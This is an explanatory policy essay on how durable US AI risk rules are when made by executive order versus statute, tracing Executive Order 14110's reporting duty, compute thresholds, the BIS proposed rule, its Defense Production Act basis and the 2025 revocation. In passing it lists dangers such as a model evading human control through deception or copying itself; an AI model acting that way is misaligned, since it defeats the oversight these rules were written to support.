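# How durable are AI risk rules made by executive order, compared with rules made by statute?

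## What kinds of rule are there, and what makes one durable?

An executive order is a written directive from the US president to federal agencies. A statute is a law passed by a legislature. A government can use either to limit the risks of advanced artificial intelligence, and the US government started with an executive order for the largest AI models. In October 2023, President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, under which developers of those models had to report to the government on their training runs and safety tests. Congress had not passed a law requiring this. Biden's successor, Donald Trump, revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before the agency in charge had finished the regulation for that reporting.

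Durability and flexibility both matter when comparing kinds of rule. Durability is how long a rule stays in force, stays enforced and keeps its content. Flexibility is how quickly and easily officials can change a rule when the facts change. There is usually a trade-off between them, because whatever makes a rule hard to abolish also makes it hard to correct.

### Four instruments, from the easiest to undo to the hardest

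Agency guidance is the weakest kind of rule. An agency writes it to tell the public how it reads a statute or regulation, or how it plans to use its discretion, such as which violations it will pursue first. According to *Agency Use of Guidance Documents* (2021), a briefing by Congress's nonpartisan Congressional Research Service, guidance carries no force of law and generally binds neither companies nor the agency. An agency can usually issue or withdraw it without consulting the public. Companies may still feel pressure to comply, and courts sometimes treat a document as binding even when the agency calls it guidance. The federal appeals court in Washington declined to review an Environmental Protection Agency document on mining permits because nobody had to obey it. The court did review the agency's guidance on air-pollution monitoring, despite a standard disclaimer that it was only guidance,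 because state authorities had to act on it.

An executive order, signed by the president alone, ranks above guidance because it binds the agencies and officials under him. Richards (2021) notes in *Executive Orders* that neither the Constitution nor any statute gives a general definition of the term. The White House budget office and Justice Department lawyers normally review a draft, but a president who skips those steps faces no legal consequence. An order stays in force after its author leaves office, until a court strikes it down or a president changes or revokes it. Revoking it takes only the president's signature, with no vote or public comment. In April 1992 George H. W. Bush ordered most federal contractors to post a notice that employees did not have to join a union. Bill Clinton revoked that order in February 1993, George W. Bush brought the policy back in February 2001, and Barack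 Obama ended it again in January 2009.

Congress can pass a bill to override an order that rests on power it delegated, but the president can veto the bill. *Reversing Executive Action* (Shtrakman 2017) describes what happened to a 2001 order that gave former presidents more room to withhold their papers. The House of Representatives voted 333 to 93 to repeal it in 2007, after which one senator reportedly held up the bill. Historians sued, and after years of litigation a judge blocked one section. Obama then revoked the whole order on his first full day in office. Roger Porter, who worked in the White House under three presidents, told Harvard Kennedy School in 2025 that a successor's freedom to revoke is in some ways the most powerful check on executive orders, and that every incoming president now uses it routinely.

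A president cannot use an executive order to impose a duty on a private company unless the Constitution or an act of Congress provides the power to do so. The Supreme Court applied that principle in 1952, in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, when it struck down President Truman's order to seize most of the country's steel mills during the Korean War. No statute authorised the seizure, and Congress had rejected that method five years earlier. Courts still use the framework from Justice Robert Jackson's concurring opinion, under which a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised the action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when he acts against Congress's will.

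So a president who wants to reach companies looks for a statute that already delegates the power, such as the Defense Production Act (DPA), a 1950 law on industrial readiness for national defence. Trump invoked it in April 2020 to keep meat plants running during the pandemic, and Biden's lawyers based the AI reporting duty on it. But a statute may grant less power than the president assumed. According to the National Agricultural Law Center's *Supreme Court Vacates IEEPA Tariffs* (2026), the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in February 2026 that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, on which Trump had based import tariffs, did not authorise tariffs. An order that binds companies can therefore end because a later president revokes it or because a court finds that the statute does not authorise it. Congress can fix the second problem by ratifying the order later. Richards cites a 1923 order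 creating an oil reserve in Alaska. The Supreme Court held that Congress had ratified it in the Alaska Statehood Act, so any gap in the president's original authority no longer mattered.

A regulation is a rule that an agency issues under power given by a statute, and it legally binds both companies and the agency. To issue one, an agency ordinarily publishes a proposal, takes public comments, answers the significant ones, publishes a final text, and generally waits at least 30 days before the text takes effect (Bowers and Sheffner, 2021, *Agency Rescissions of Legislative Rules*). To repeal a regulation, the agency normally has to repeat this process and give reasons that a court can review, though there are exceptions, including one for "good cause". An executive order is easier to undo. In January 2021, Biden revoked a Trump order on how agencies should handle guidance, and the order ended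 that day. But some agencies had written its requirements into regulations, and the Department of Energy took public comments on a proposal before rescinding its own.

A statute needs a majority in both houses of Congress and the president's signature, or two thirds of each house to override his veto. It can bind companies, agencies and the president himself. Undoing it takes another statute or a court ruling that it is unconstitutional. Congress has little room to relax this requirement. The Line Item Veto Act let the president cancel individual provisions of bills he had signed, but the Supreme Court struck it down in 1998 because the Constitution does not let him change a law that way.

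Some state legislatures have also passed statutes on AI. Federal law can displace a state law, a process called preemption. A legislature can include a sunset clause in a statute, which ends the law on a set date unless the legislature renews it.

### In force, enforced, unchanged

The ranking above concerns formal survival, but a rule can survive formally while little of it remains. Durability can mean three things. A rule is in force if nobody has repealed it and no court has struck it down. It is enforced if officials collect the reports and penalise those who fail to file. It is unchanged in content if it still demands the same things of the same people.

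The Corporate Transparency Act, a law against money laundering, has lasted in only one of these senses. Congress enacted it on 1 January 2021. It required many companies to tell the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the Treasury, who really owned or controlled them. FinCEN's reporting regulation took effect three years later. Judges in Texas blocked it for some weeks, and the last nationwide court order against it stopped applying on 18 February 2025. On 2 March, the U.S. Department of the Treasury (2025) announced it was suspending enforcement, and later that month it removed the duty for American companies.

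Treasury did this without going back to Congress. The Act allowed the Treasury Secretary to exempt any class of company whose reports would not serve the public interest and would not be highly useful to law enforcement, provided the Attorney General and the Secretary of Homeland Security agreed in writing. The Secretary used that power to exempt every company created in the United States. FinCEN's *Beneficial Ownership Information Reporting Requirement Revision and Deadline Extension* (2025) is an interim final rule, which takes effect before the agency takes comments on it. FinCEN said the change of administration on 20 January 2025 had led to a fresh weighing of costs and benefits. In August 2026, the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (2026) made the exemption permanent and added that FinCEN would delete the information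 Americans had already filed.

The statute is still on the books, and a federal appeals court upheld it while the interim rule was in effect, as JD Supra's *The Eleventh Circuit Upholds the CTA, But the Compliance Picture Remains Unsettled* recounts. For American companies, though, enforcement ended about six weeks after the inauguration, not much later than an executive order would have been revoked. Enforcement could end that quickly because of the exemption clause. A new administration can neglect a duty that Congress writes into the statute itself, but cannot delete it. When Congress lets an agency decide who must comply, the duty is only about as durable as the agency's regulation. A later Treasury could also use the clause to narrow the exemption by regulation, although it would have to collect the deleted data again.

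It is also not always good for a rule's content to stay the same. A duty to report a company's owners can still make sense after decades without changes, but a duty that depends on a measurement of AI models probably cannot. The measurement regulators have chosen is a clear example.

### Training compute and the compute threshold

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, illustrate it with an Nvidia A100, a chip widely used for AI, which can perform 312 trillion operations a second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 in a week. Multiplying the weekly figure by the number of chips and the number of weeks approximates the training compute, since real chips do not run at full speed all the time. A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which legal duties apply. Biden's order set its threshold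 at 10^26 operations, which would take about 530,000 A100s running at full speed for a week, or roughly 10,000 for a year. The European Union's AI Act, a statute in force since August 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training compute exceeds 10^25 operations.

Regulators picked this number because it is available early, not because it measures danger well. A developer can estimate training compute before a training run begins, from the chips it has reserved and the time it plans to use them. Direct tests of what a model can do must wait until the model exists, by which time the developer has spent the money and may have a dangerous system on its servers. European guidelines make use of this early estimate: a provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks once a model meets the threshold or is expected to. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model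 thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* quotes the reasoning that large training runs take "considerable planning", including the advance allocation of computing resources, so the provider can know beforehand that a model will meet the threshold.

Training compute is also cheap to count, and the companies that rent out computing power can check it without seeing the developer's secrets. Because it rises with cost, the burden falls on firms that can afford it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, published in 2025, accepts most of this case but cautions against using training compute alone, partly because better algorithms may force very frequent updates.

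The weaknesses of training-compute thresholds have grown since 2023. Heim and Koessler already reported that techniques applied after the main training run could improve a model as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) points out that the European and American thresholds do not count the computation a model uses while running, although developers now get much of their improvement by letting models reason for longer before they answer. He would keep thresholds as a first screen.

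Even the advice on how to count training compute has changed. In 2024 Heim and Koessler advised regulators to count only the main training run, because the rest was small and awkward to measure. A year later *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission that Heim co-wrote, recommended counting all computation that directly shapes the deployed model, with listed exceptions. The study added that its advice would probably have been different a year earlier. A legislature that had written the first method into a statute would have needed a second statute to adopt the new one.

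### A trigger is different from an acceptable level of risk

Crossing a compute threshold triggers duties for a company, such as notifying an authority or running tests, but does not mean that the model is too dangerous to build or sell. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) treats compute thresholds as an initial filter and reserves the term "risk threshold" for a limit on acceptable risk. Other industries have such limits. In American aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulators regard a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year, and as broadly acceptable below one in a million.

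AI companies mostly use capability thresholds, which require a company to add certain safeguards once a model can do a certain dangerous thing. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, a 2026 survey, describes these thresholds as the usual substitute for a stated level of acceptable risk. Many companies also judge marginal risk, the extra danger compared with some baseline, and their conclusions depend heavily on which baseline they pick.

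Koessler and colleagues give good reasons for stating a limit on risk outright. A limit fixed in advance makes it harder for a company to talk itself into a launch, and it leaves engineers free to choose the safeguards. But they don't recommend relying on one yet, because estimates of AI risk are too unreliable and a hard numerical limit would reward companies for producing low estimates. They advise companies to use risk thresholds to help choose capability thresholds, and to base decisions mainly on the capability thresholds. They also argue that regulators are the most legitimate actors to decide how much risk is acceptable, since the decision trades one group's safety against another's benefit.

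A trigger is a technical setting that becomes outdated, so someone must be able to change it quickly. There is a much stronger case for having a legislature set, or at least authorise, an acceptable level of risk, because that is a political choice. Executive Order 14110 contained a trigger but no acceptable level of risk. When Trump revoked the order in January 2025, the trigger was removed, and companies continued to decide for themselves how much risk to accept.

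## What did Executive Order 14110 require, and on what authority?

Executive Order 14110, which Biden signed on 30 October 2023, mostly gave instructions to federal agencies. Section 4.2 also affected private companies, because it told the Secretary of Commerce to require reports from AI developers within 90 days. To do this, the order needed a test for which companies it covered and a statute that let the government demand the information.

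### Which models and computers the order covered

The reporting duty applied to what the order called dual-use foundation models. The order defined these as models that are trained on broad data, generally by self-supervision (predicting parts of the data without human labels), have at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers adjusted in training), and work across a wide range of contexts (Federal Register, 2023). They also had to perform very well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or be easy to modify so that they did.

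The order's examples of such tasks were making it much easier for non-experts to build or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; automatically finding and exploiting software flaws for powerful cyberattacks; and evading human control through deception. A model that could do these tasks met the definition even if it had safeguards against them. For example, a model that refused to explain how to grow a pathogen still counted if it would explain once someone removed the refusals.

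A developer cannot check whether a model meets the order's danger condition before the model exists. Section 4.2(b) therefore required the Secretary of Commerce, after consulting the Secretaries of State, Defense and Energy and the Director of National Intelligence, to define technical conditions that officials could measure, and to update them regularly. Until the Secretary defined them, interim thresholds in the order applied.

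For most models, the interim threshold was more than 10^26 operations of training compute. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, it was more than 10^23. The order gives no reason for the lower figure, but biological models were much smaller than general language models at the time, and a threshold of 10^26 would have missed them. A developer could have crossed the lower threshold and still argued that its model was not a dual-use foundation model, because the definition required training on "broad data" and at least tens of billions of parameters. A model trained mostly on DNA has not learned from broad data, and few such models were that large.

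Owners of large computing clusters also had to report, even if they had no training run planned. A cluster counted if it was in a single data centre, had network links of over 100 gigabits per second between its machines, and had a theoretical maximum speed of 10^20 operations per second for training AI.

The cluster figure makes more sense next to the model threshold. A cluster at the reporting line, running at its theoretical maximum, would reach 10^26 operations in

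10^26 ÷ 10^20 = 10^6 seconds,

or about 11.6 days. Built from Nvidia A100s, it would need about 320,000 chips. At a third of peak speed, the same run would take about 35 days. A cluster a tenth of the size would fall below the reporting line but could still reach 10^26 in 116 days at full speed. Its owner would then have had to report the training run, though not the cluster. So the cluster line picked out the organisations that could cross the model threshold within weeks.

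The order did not explain how to count the operations. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, point out that it left unclear whether to include fine-tuning, which is further training on specially chosen data after the main run. Suppose a developer uses 9 × 10^25 operations in the main run and another 2 × 10^25 in fine-tuning. The developer has to report only if the two figures are added, for a total of 1.1 × 10^26. Pistillo and Villalobos recommend counting fine-tuning once it exceeds 15% of the original training compute, because in their data it improves performance measurably at about that level. Here it is 22%, so they would count it.

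The order also didn't address model reuse, in which a developer trains a new model with the help of an existing one, for instance on its outputs. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that this can cut the compute needed by up to a factor of ten, though they warn that this figure comes from experiments not designed to measure the saving. At that upper end, a model that would take 3 × 10^26 operations from scratch might take 3 × 10^25 and go unreported.

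### What companies had to report

Companies developing a potential dual-use foundation model, or showing an intent to develop one, had to report their current and planned training, including how they protected it against sophisticated attackers. They also had to disclose who owned and held the model's weights (the parameters that make up the model) and how they guarded them. They had to share the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave, and the measures they had taken in response.

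The order told the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's standards agency, to write guidance on red-team testing within 270 days. Until the guidance was ready, companies had to report any tests they had run on four dangers: help with biological weapons, the discovery and exploitation of software flaws, the use of software to influence real or virtual events, and a model's ability to copy itself.

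As worded, the reporting requirement made companies disclose test results but did not make them run tests. A company that had never tested its model for help with biological weapons had no results to send, while one whose tests showed substantial help had to report this and could then release the model. Sections 4.2(a) and (b) set no level of danger above which a company had to stop, and required no permit for training or release. Companies had to describe the steps they had taken "to meet safety objectives", but the order did not define those objectives.

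Section 4.2(c) of the order told the Secretary of Commerce to propose regulations requiring US cloud providers to report any foreign customer who used their machines to train a large model with potential for malicious cyber activity. The interim test was narrower than the one for American developers, because the model had to need more than 10^26 operations and the customer had to train it on a cluster that met the cluster conditions. A foreign customer who trained such a model for four months on a cluster a tenth of the required size would not have met this test, although an American developer doing the same thing had to report.

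The duty on American developers rested on the Defense Production Act, but Biden's message to Congress, printed as *House Document 118-75*, placed this part under a continuing national emergency over foreign cyberattacks, which Obama had declared in 2015.

### From a survey to a proposed regulation

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that also administers export controls, implemented the reporting requirement. On 26 January 2024, two days before the 90-day deadline, it sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning potential dual-use foundation models. BIS already had White House clearance under paperwork law for surveys of defence-related industries, and it did not have to write a new regulation first.

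The survey collected information once, but the order required reports "on an ongoing basis". BIS proposed a regulation for that on 11 September 2024, more than ten months after Biden signed the order. Under the proposed quarterly schedule (Federal Register, 2024), anyone who had carried out a covered activity, or planned one within the next six months, would notify BIS by email on 15 January, 15 April, 15 July or 15 October. BIS would then send detailed questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer, 14 days to complete an unfinished answer and seven days to respond to requests for clarification. A company that dropped below the thresholds would still have to confirm each quarter, for the next seven quarters, that it had nothing to report.

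The duty covered US citizens and permanent residents, anyone in the United States, and organisations formed under US law, including their foreign branches. It extended beyond businesses, and BIS noted that it could cover universities and research centres.

BIS kept the main number and changed the conditions around it:

| | Order's interim conditions (October 2023) | BIS proposal (September 2024) |
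|---|---|---|
| General model | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations |
| Model trained mainly on biological sequences | More than 10^23 operations | Left to a separate survey |
| Cluster speed | 10^20 operations per second | More than 10^20 operations per second, without sparsity |
| Cluster network | Over 100 gigabits per second | Over 300 gigabits per second |
| Cluster location | A single data centre | No condition |

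"Without sparsity" excludes the higher speeds that chip makers quote for calculations that skip zeros. The faster network requirement would have exempted some clusters, while dropping the single-building condition would have brought others under the rule. A company could no longer have stayed below the threshold by spreading its machines over neighbouring data centres.

BIS also settled some of the rules for counting operations. It counted a multiplication followed by an addition, the basic step in training, as two operations. Counting them as one would have halved a company's total. The proposal defined training to include fine-tuning, which partly closed the gap that Pistillo and Villalobos describe, but it did not explicitly tell companies to add fine-tuning to the main run.

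BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the reporting thresholds, all of them well-resourced technology companies, and that reporting would take them 5,000 hours a year in total. It said the 10^26 threshold was above "all or virtually all models in use". Pistillo and Villalobos found no known model above it at the end of 2024, when about 20 models exceeded the European Union's threshold of 10^25. The duty to report plans therefore mattered more than the duty to report finished models, because it could apply to a company preparing its first run above 10^26.

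The proposal went beyond the order in one respect. BIS wrote that section 4.2(a)(i) required companies to report on four subjects, but the order lists only the first three. The fourth was "other information pertaining to the safety and reliability" of the models, or any activities or risks that raised national security concerns. This would have let BIS ask about almost anything related to a model's safety.

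The proposal would also have made the thresholds harder to change. Under the order, the Secretary could set new technical conditions after consulting the other officials, and the order itself required no public comment. The proposed regulation would have written 10^26 and the cluster figures into the Code of Federal Regulations. BIS expected to update them as the technology advanced, but would normally have had to use the slower process of rulemaking.

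The comment period closed on 11 October 2024. BIS had not issued a final rule when Trump rescinded the order through Executive Order 14148 on 20 January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

### How BIS tied safety tests to national defence

The Defense Production Act (DPA) is mainly a law about supply. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes its three surviving titles. Title I lets the president make companies put government contracts first. Title III lets him use loans, purchases and subsidies to expand production of goods needed for national defence. Title VII contains definitions and general powers.

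Biden's lawyers relied on section 705 of the Defense Production Act, in Title VII. It lets the president obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", and require reports and records from any person, as he judges necessary or appropriate to enforce or administer the Act. This includes information for studies of how well the country's industrial base can support national defence. An earlier order, Executive Order 13603, had delegated the power to the Commerce Department, which passed it on to BIS.

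BIS then had to explain why a study of the industrial base should ask about red-team tests. In the proposed rule, it first argued that makers of aircraft, tanks and missile launchers already used AI to improve manoeuvrability and accuracy, and that makers of signals-intelligence equipment used it to filter out noise. Dual-use foundation models could improve such products further, and other countries were already working to put them into their own defences. BIS concluded that the government needed to know how many American companies were building these models, or had the hardware to do so, to judge whether it should stimulate more development.

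So far, BIS's argument resembles the case for an ordinary industrial survey. BIS then argued that a model that behaves unpredictably could cause fatal accidents in military use, so the government needed to know how developers had tested its reliability. The government also needed to know how developers protected a model, because an enemy might disable or manipulate it. Finally, foreign adversaries or terrorists might use a model to develop weapons. BIS said it needed to know about dangerous capabilities so that the government could decide whether to invest in countermeasures, or make sure that safeguards against theft and misuse were adequate.

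The link to military supply is weaker for biological weapons risk than for reliability. Any buyer, including the armed forces, would ask whether a model is reliable. The risk that a model could help someone make a biological weapon is mostly a public safety concern, and it would matter just as much if the armed forces never bought the model.

### Did this stretch the statute?

No court ruled on BIS's reading of section 705 before the revocation, so the dispute depends on the section's text and purpose. Critics have reason to doubt that Congress meant the section to support safety oversight of an industry. Most BIS surveys ask about matters such as employment, supply chains, finances, production and research spending. BIS said in the proposed rule that some also include "a few non-standard questions", but such questions made up most of the AI reports. The reporting duty also applied to every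 model above the threshold, whether or not its developer sold anything to the military. The proposal named no loan, purchase or subsidy under the Act that the information would help officials decide on.

BIS can draw several responses from the text of the section. Congress wrote that the power "includes" industry studies, which suggests that it extends beyond them. Congress also expressly mentioned reports and records, and gave the president discretion over what is necessary. The Act's definition of national defence covers homeland security as well as military production. The government also can't tell in advance which models the armed forces will want, so a survey limited to current suppliers would miss the companies it most needed to know about.

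Ongoing reporting is a smaller difficulty. The passage BIS relied on does not limit the government to asking once, although a quarterly duty looks more like permanent supervision than a study. The Act also bars the government from publishing confidential information from these surveys unless the president determines that withholding it would harm national defence.

Other critics object to the DPA's expansion in general. In *The Defense Production Act*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Grabow (2026) argues that presidents of both parties have turned a wartime law into a general tool of economic intervention by stretching the idea of national defence. His main complaint is about subsidies, and some members of Congress made a similar one when Biden used Title III to support clean energy. This complaint has less force against section 4.2, because a duty to report does not spend public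 money, reorder anyone's contracts or favour one company over another. But the legal basis was still politically exposed, because critics who thought the Act had already grown too far could treat AI safety reporting as another example, whatever the merits of the reports.

Presidents can reply that Congress has kept renewing the Act while they used it broadly. The renewals are weak evidence that Congress approved any particular use, since it has often renewed the Act by changing a date in a much larger bill.

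BIS probably had the better argument that the text of section 705 allowed it to require some reports, but a weaker argument for requiring as much information as it did, particularly under the catch-all item. Unlike the emergency statute behind Trump's tariffs, which did not authorise tariffs at all, section 705 does authorise the government to require reports, so a challenger would have had to attack the purpose of these particular reports.

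The DPA also limited what the order could do. Section 705 lets the president obtain information, but not forbid a training run or block a release. Title I covers the order in which companies fill contracts, and Title III covers financing. A president who wanted a licensing system or a binding limit on risk would have needed a different statute, and probably a new one. Stopping at disclosure was partly a policy choice, but the order's lawyers would have had trouble finding support in the DPA for much more.

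### When the Act's own powers expire

Revoking the order left section 705 in place. A later president could use that section to impose a similar reporting duty, but only while Congress keeps it in force. The DPA has had a sunset clause since 1950, and Congress has renewed the Act at least 53 times, according to the budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense. Congress has sometimes let parts of the Act expire. In 1953 it renewed only three of the original seven titles, ending the president's powers to requisition property, control wages and prices, settle labour disputes and restrict consumer and property loans.

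The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) lists four provisions that are exempt from the Act's sunset clause. Section 705, the authority for the AI reporting duty, is not among them, so it expires with most of the Act.

Most of the Defense Production Act has already lapsed once since the order was revoked. Congress missed the 30 September 2025 deadline to renew it, and the lapse lasted until Trump signed a spending law on 12 November, the date given in the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of Continuing Appropriations for FY2026 (Division A of P.L. 119-37)* (2025). That law extended the Act only to 30 January 2026. The annual defence act of December 2025 then extended it to 30 September 2026, as the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) explains. An earlier lapse lasted from October 1990 to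 August 1991.

A stopgap spending bill, whose text appears in the Congressional Record (2026), extended the DPA's deadline from September 30 to December 11, 2026, and made no other change to the Act. The Senate passed the bill 90–6 and the House 370–48, and it became law on September 2, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. The large majorities are weak evidence of support for the DPA, because the bill also kept most of the government funded.

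The DPA Modernization Act of 2026 would extend the expiring powers to 30 September 2031. The House Financial Services Committee approved it 41–0 in April 2026, but by mid-August no senator had introduced a matching bill. The House bill would also narrow Title I by letting a president prioritize government contracts only after a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. That limit would not affect a reporting duty based on section 705.

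If BIS had finished its rule on the proposed schedule, AI companies would have had to notify it by 15 October 2025, during the lapse, when BIS could not have relied on section 705 to demand the notification. The notification due on 15 January 2027 would depend on Congress renewing the Act beyond 11 December 2026.

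## What survived the revocation of January 2025?

Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on his first day back in office through Executive Order 14148, published as *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (The White House, 2025). The new order revokes 78 of Biden's orders and memoranda, and section 2(ggg) lists the AI order by number, date and title only. The reasons given before the list concern diversity programmes, the border, climate policy and inflation, and the document gives no objection to the reporting requirements for AI developers.

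Three days later Trump signed Executive Order 14179, on "removing barriers" to American leadership in AI, and some papers wrongly attribute the revocation to that order. The mistake is understandable, because its first section says that "this order revokes certain existing AI policies and directives". No later section revokes anything, and section 5 deals with what should happen after "the revoked Executive Order 14110" (Federal Register, 2025). The notes to the US Code, reproduced by CustomsMobile, attribute the revocation to section 2(ggg) of the order Trump had signed three days earlier. Trump did the same in a letter to the Speaker of the House in March 2025. He sent the letter under the emergency-powers laws because Biden's order had amended an order declaring a national emergency.

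Revoking an executive order ends the president's instructions to agencies, but it does not undo what they have already done. A memo that the budget office has issued, or an office that a department has opened, continues until someone with authority over it changes it. Trump therefore had to order reviews of what agencies had done. Executive Order 14148 told two White House policy directors to review everything agencies had done under the 78 listed actions. For AI, Executive Order 14179 separately told the president's advisers on science, AI and national security to find any action that hindered American "global AI dominance". Agencies then had to suspend, revise or rescind those actions, as far as the law allowed. If an agency could not do so immediately, it had to grant every available exemption until it could.

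*President Trump Revokes Biden Administration's AI EO* (2025), an alert from the law firm Wiley, notes that the Biden administration reported meeting the order's goals by the end of 2024, except for a few due in 2025. But an agency could meet a deadline by publishing a draft. For example, the order told the Commerce Department only to propose a regulation for cloud providers, so publishing the proposal completed the department's task. The two regulations that would have put continuing duties on private companies were both still drafts when Trump took office.

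By late 2026 the main parts of the order, and the older risk framework that it built on, had ended up as follows:

| Part | Statute behind it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Reports from AI developers and cluster owners | Defense Production Act, which allows the government to demand reports | Duty ended; BIS did not finish its rule |
| Customer checks by cloud providers | International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which allows such rules in an emergency | Still a proposal |
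| AI Safety Institute | None that created it | Renamed CAISI in June 2025, and renamed again in 2026 |
| Budget office memos on federal AI use | Two statutes that require guidance and inventories | Replaced in April 2025 |
| NIST's AI risk framework | A 2020 statute that told NIST to write it | Still available, still voluntary |
| Screening of synthetic DNA orders | None that required it | Trump ordered a revision in May 2025, which missed its August deadline |

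### The two unfinished regulations

Boak (2024) noted in *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act* that the Biden administration was also considering legislation when BIS sent out its survey in January 2024. Congress passed none, so the continuing duty depended on BIS's proposed regulation. In February 2026, *Docket No. 240905-0231* on FR Tracker, an index of Federal Register documents, still listed only the proposal. BIS had published neither a final rule nor a withdrawal notice. The threshold of 10^26 operations survived because state legislatures later put it into statutes.

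The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) could legally have finished the rule without Biden's order. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, reproduces the proposed text, which cites the Defense Production Act, Executive Order 13603 and Executive Order 14110 as its authority. Trump had revoked only the last. The proposal also contained its own thresholds and its own definition of a dual-use foundation model, so BIS could have deleted one citation and gone ahead. In 2024 BIS had called the information it would collect "vital" to ensuring that AI models were safe and reliable. It kept its power to ask for that information after the change of president, but nobody above it was directing it to do so.

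Section 705 does not require the president to ask for reports, which makes it a weak foundation for the reporting duty. Executive Order 14148 states that it does not impair any authority that the law gives to an agency, but this did not protect the reporting duty, because officials can leave a discretionary authority unused indefinitely.

The cloud proposal is a better test, because only part of it came from Biden's order. On 19 January 2021, the last full day of his first term, Trump signed Executive Order 13984, which directed the Commerce Department to make American cloud providers check the identity of their foreign customers. Biden left it in place, and his AI order added reports on foreigners who train large models. *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), a proposal from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), combined the two. It would have required cloud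 providers and their foreign resellers to run customer identification programmes, which BIS compared with the "know your customer" checks in other industries.

The revocation removed the basis for only half of the proposed cloud rule, the part about AI training. Trump's list of 78 revoked orders begins with Executive Order 13985, one number after his own order on cloud customers, so the identity checks still had a presidential instruction behind them. The emergency over foreign cyberattacks that supported them also remained in effect, as Trump told the Speaker in March 2025. BIS could have dropped the part about AI training and finished the rest, but AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule* (2024) still lists the whole regulation as proposed. An order in force and a statute that permits the rule have not been enough to produce it in more than five years, under either party. The revocation therefore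 probably explains less about the cloud rule than it first seems to, since BIS had already been slow when both presidents wanted the checks.

### Did the law force a replacement for the federal-use memos?

The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) had issued two memos because of Biden's order. M-24-10, from March 2024, covered how agencies should test and monitor the AI systems they use and reduce the risks, and M-24-18, from October 2024, covered buying AI. Two days after the revocation, Wiley's lawyers could not say whether either memo would last. Executive Order 14179 then gave OMB 60 days to revise both "as necessary", and in April 2025 OMB replaced them with M-25-21 and M-25-22. The old memos applied until then, so federal agencies were never without guidance.

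OMB could not lawfully have withdrawn its guidance on federal use of AI without replacing it, because the AI in Government Act of 2020 requires it to issue such guidance and update it every two years for a decade. The Advancing American AI Act, which Congress passed in December 2022, also requires agencies to keep inventories of how they use AI.

The instructions for those inventories show the effect of the statute most clearly. OMB's *Guidance for 2024 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting per EO 14110* (2024) bases the duty to report on the Advancing American AI Act, Executive Order 14110 and M-24-10. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) bases it on the same Act, Executive Order 13960, which Trump signed in 2020, and M-25-21. The new administration replaced the executive order and the memo but had no power to replace the Act. Agencies still have to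 publish an annual inventory, with limited exceptions, and report any waivers they grant from the rules in the new memo.

The evidence does not show that the law forced the replacement, though. The 2020 Act required the first memo by September 2021. OMB missed that date by two and a half years and issued M-24-10 only after Biden's order had set a new deadline of 150 days. Even under a president who favoured AI safeguards, then, OMB had ignored the statute for years with no obvious penalty. In 2025 it issued the replacement in about ten weeks. The law was the same in both cases, so the difference more likely came from the president's instructions.

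Trump also had no reason to want a gap. He had promoted "trustworthy" AI in government in his first term, and the title of M-25-21 is about "accelerating" its use. An administration hostile to AI in government would have been a harder test. The statute probably did more for the inventories than for the memos, because agencies either complete an inventory or don't, while OMB can satisfy a duty to issue guidance with many different texts. M-25-21, for example, replaced Biden's separate categories of "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" AI with a single "high-impact" category, though it kept the idea of minimum safeguards for risky uses. Congress required the inventories for only about five years, so that duty is due to end in early 2028 unless Congress extends it.

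### The risk framework and DNA screening

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide to finding, measuring and managing the risks of AI systems, is older than Biden's order. In the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, Congress had told NIST to write it. NTIA, another Commerce Department agency, cited the framework in its *AI Accountability Policy Request for Comment* in April 2023, six months before the order. The order called for a companion guide on generative AI, which NIST published in July 2024.

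Revoking the order could not remove the framework, and there was no need to remove it, since it is not binding. The 2020 Act requires a guide of this kind but does not set its wording. Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which Executive Order 14179 had called for, recommended that NIST remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from the framework.

DNA screening had no comparable law behind it. Companies that make DNA to order can check orders and customers to avoid supplying part of a dangerous pathogen. As Biden's order required, the White House science office wrote a framework for these checks, which it published in April 2024. Starting in spring 2025, researchers with federal funding would have to buy from companies that followed the framework, but the government did not regulate the companies directly.

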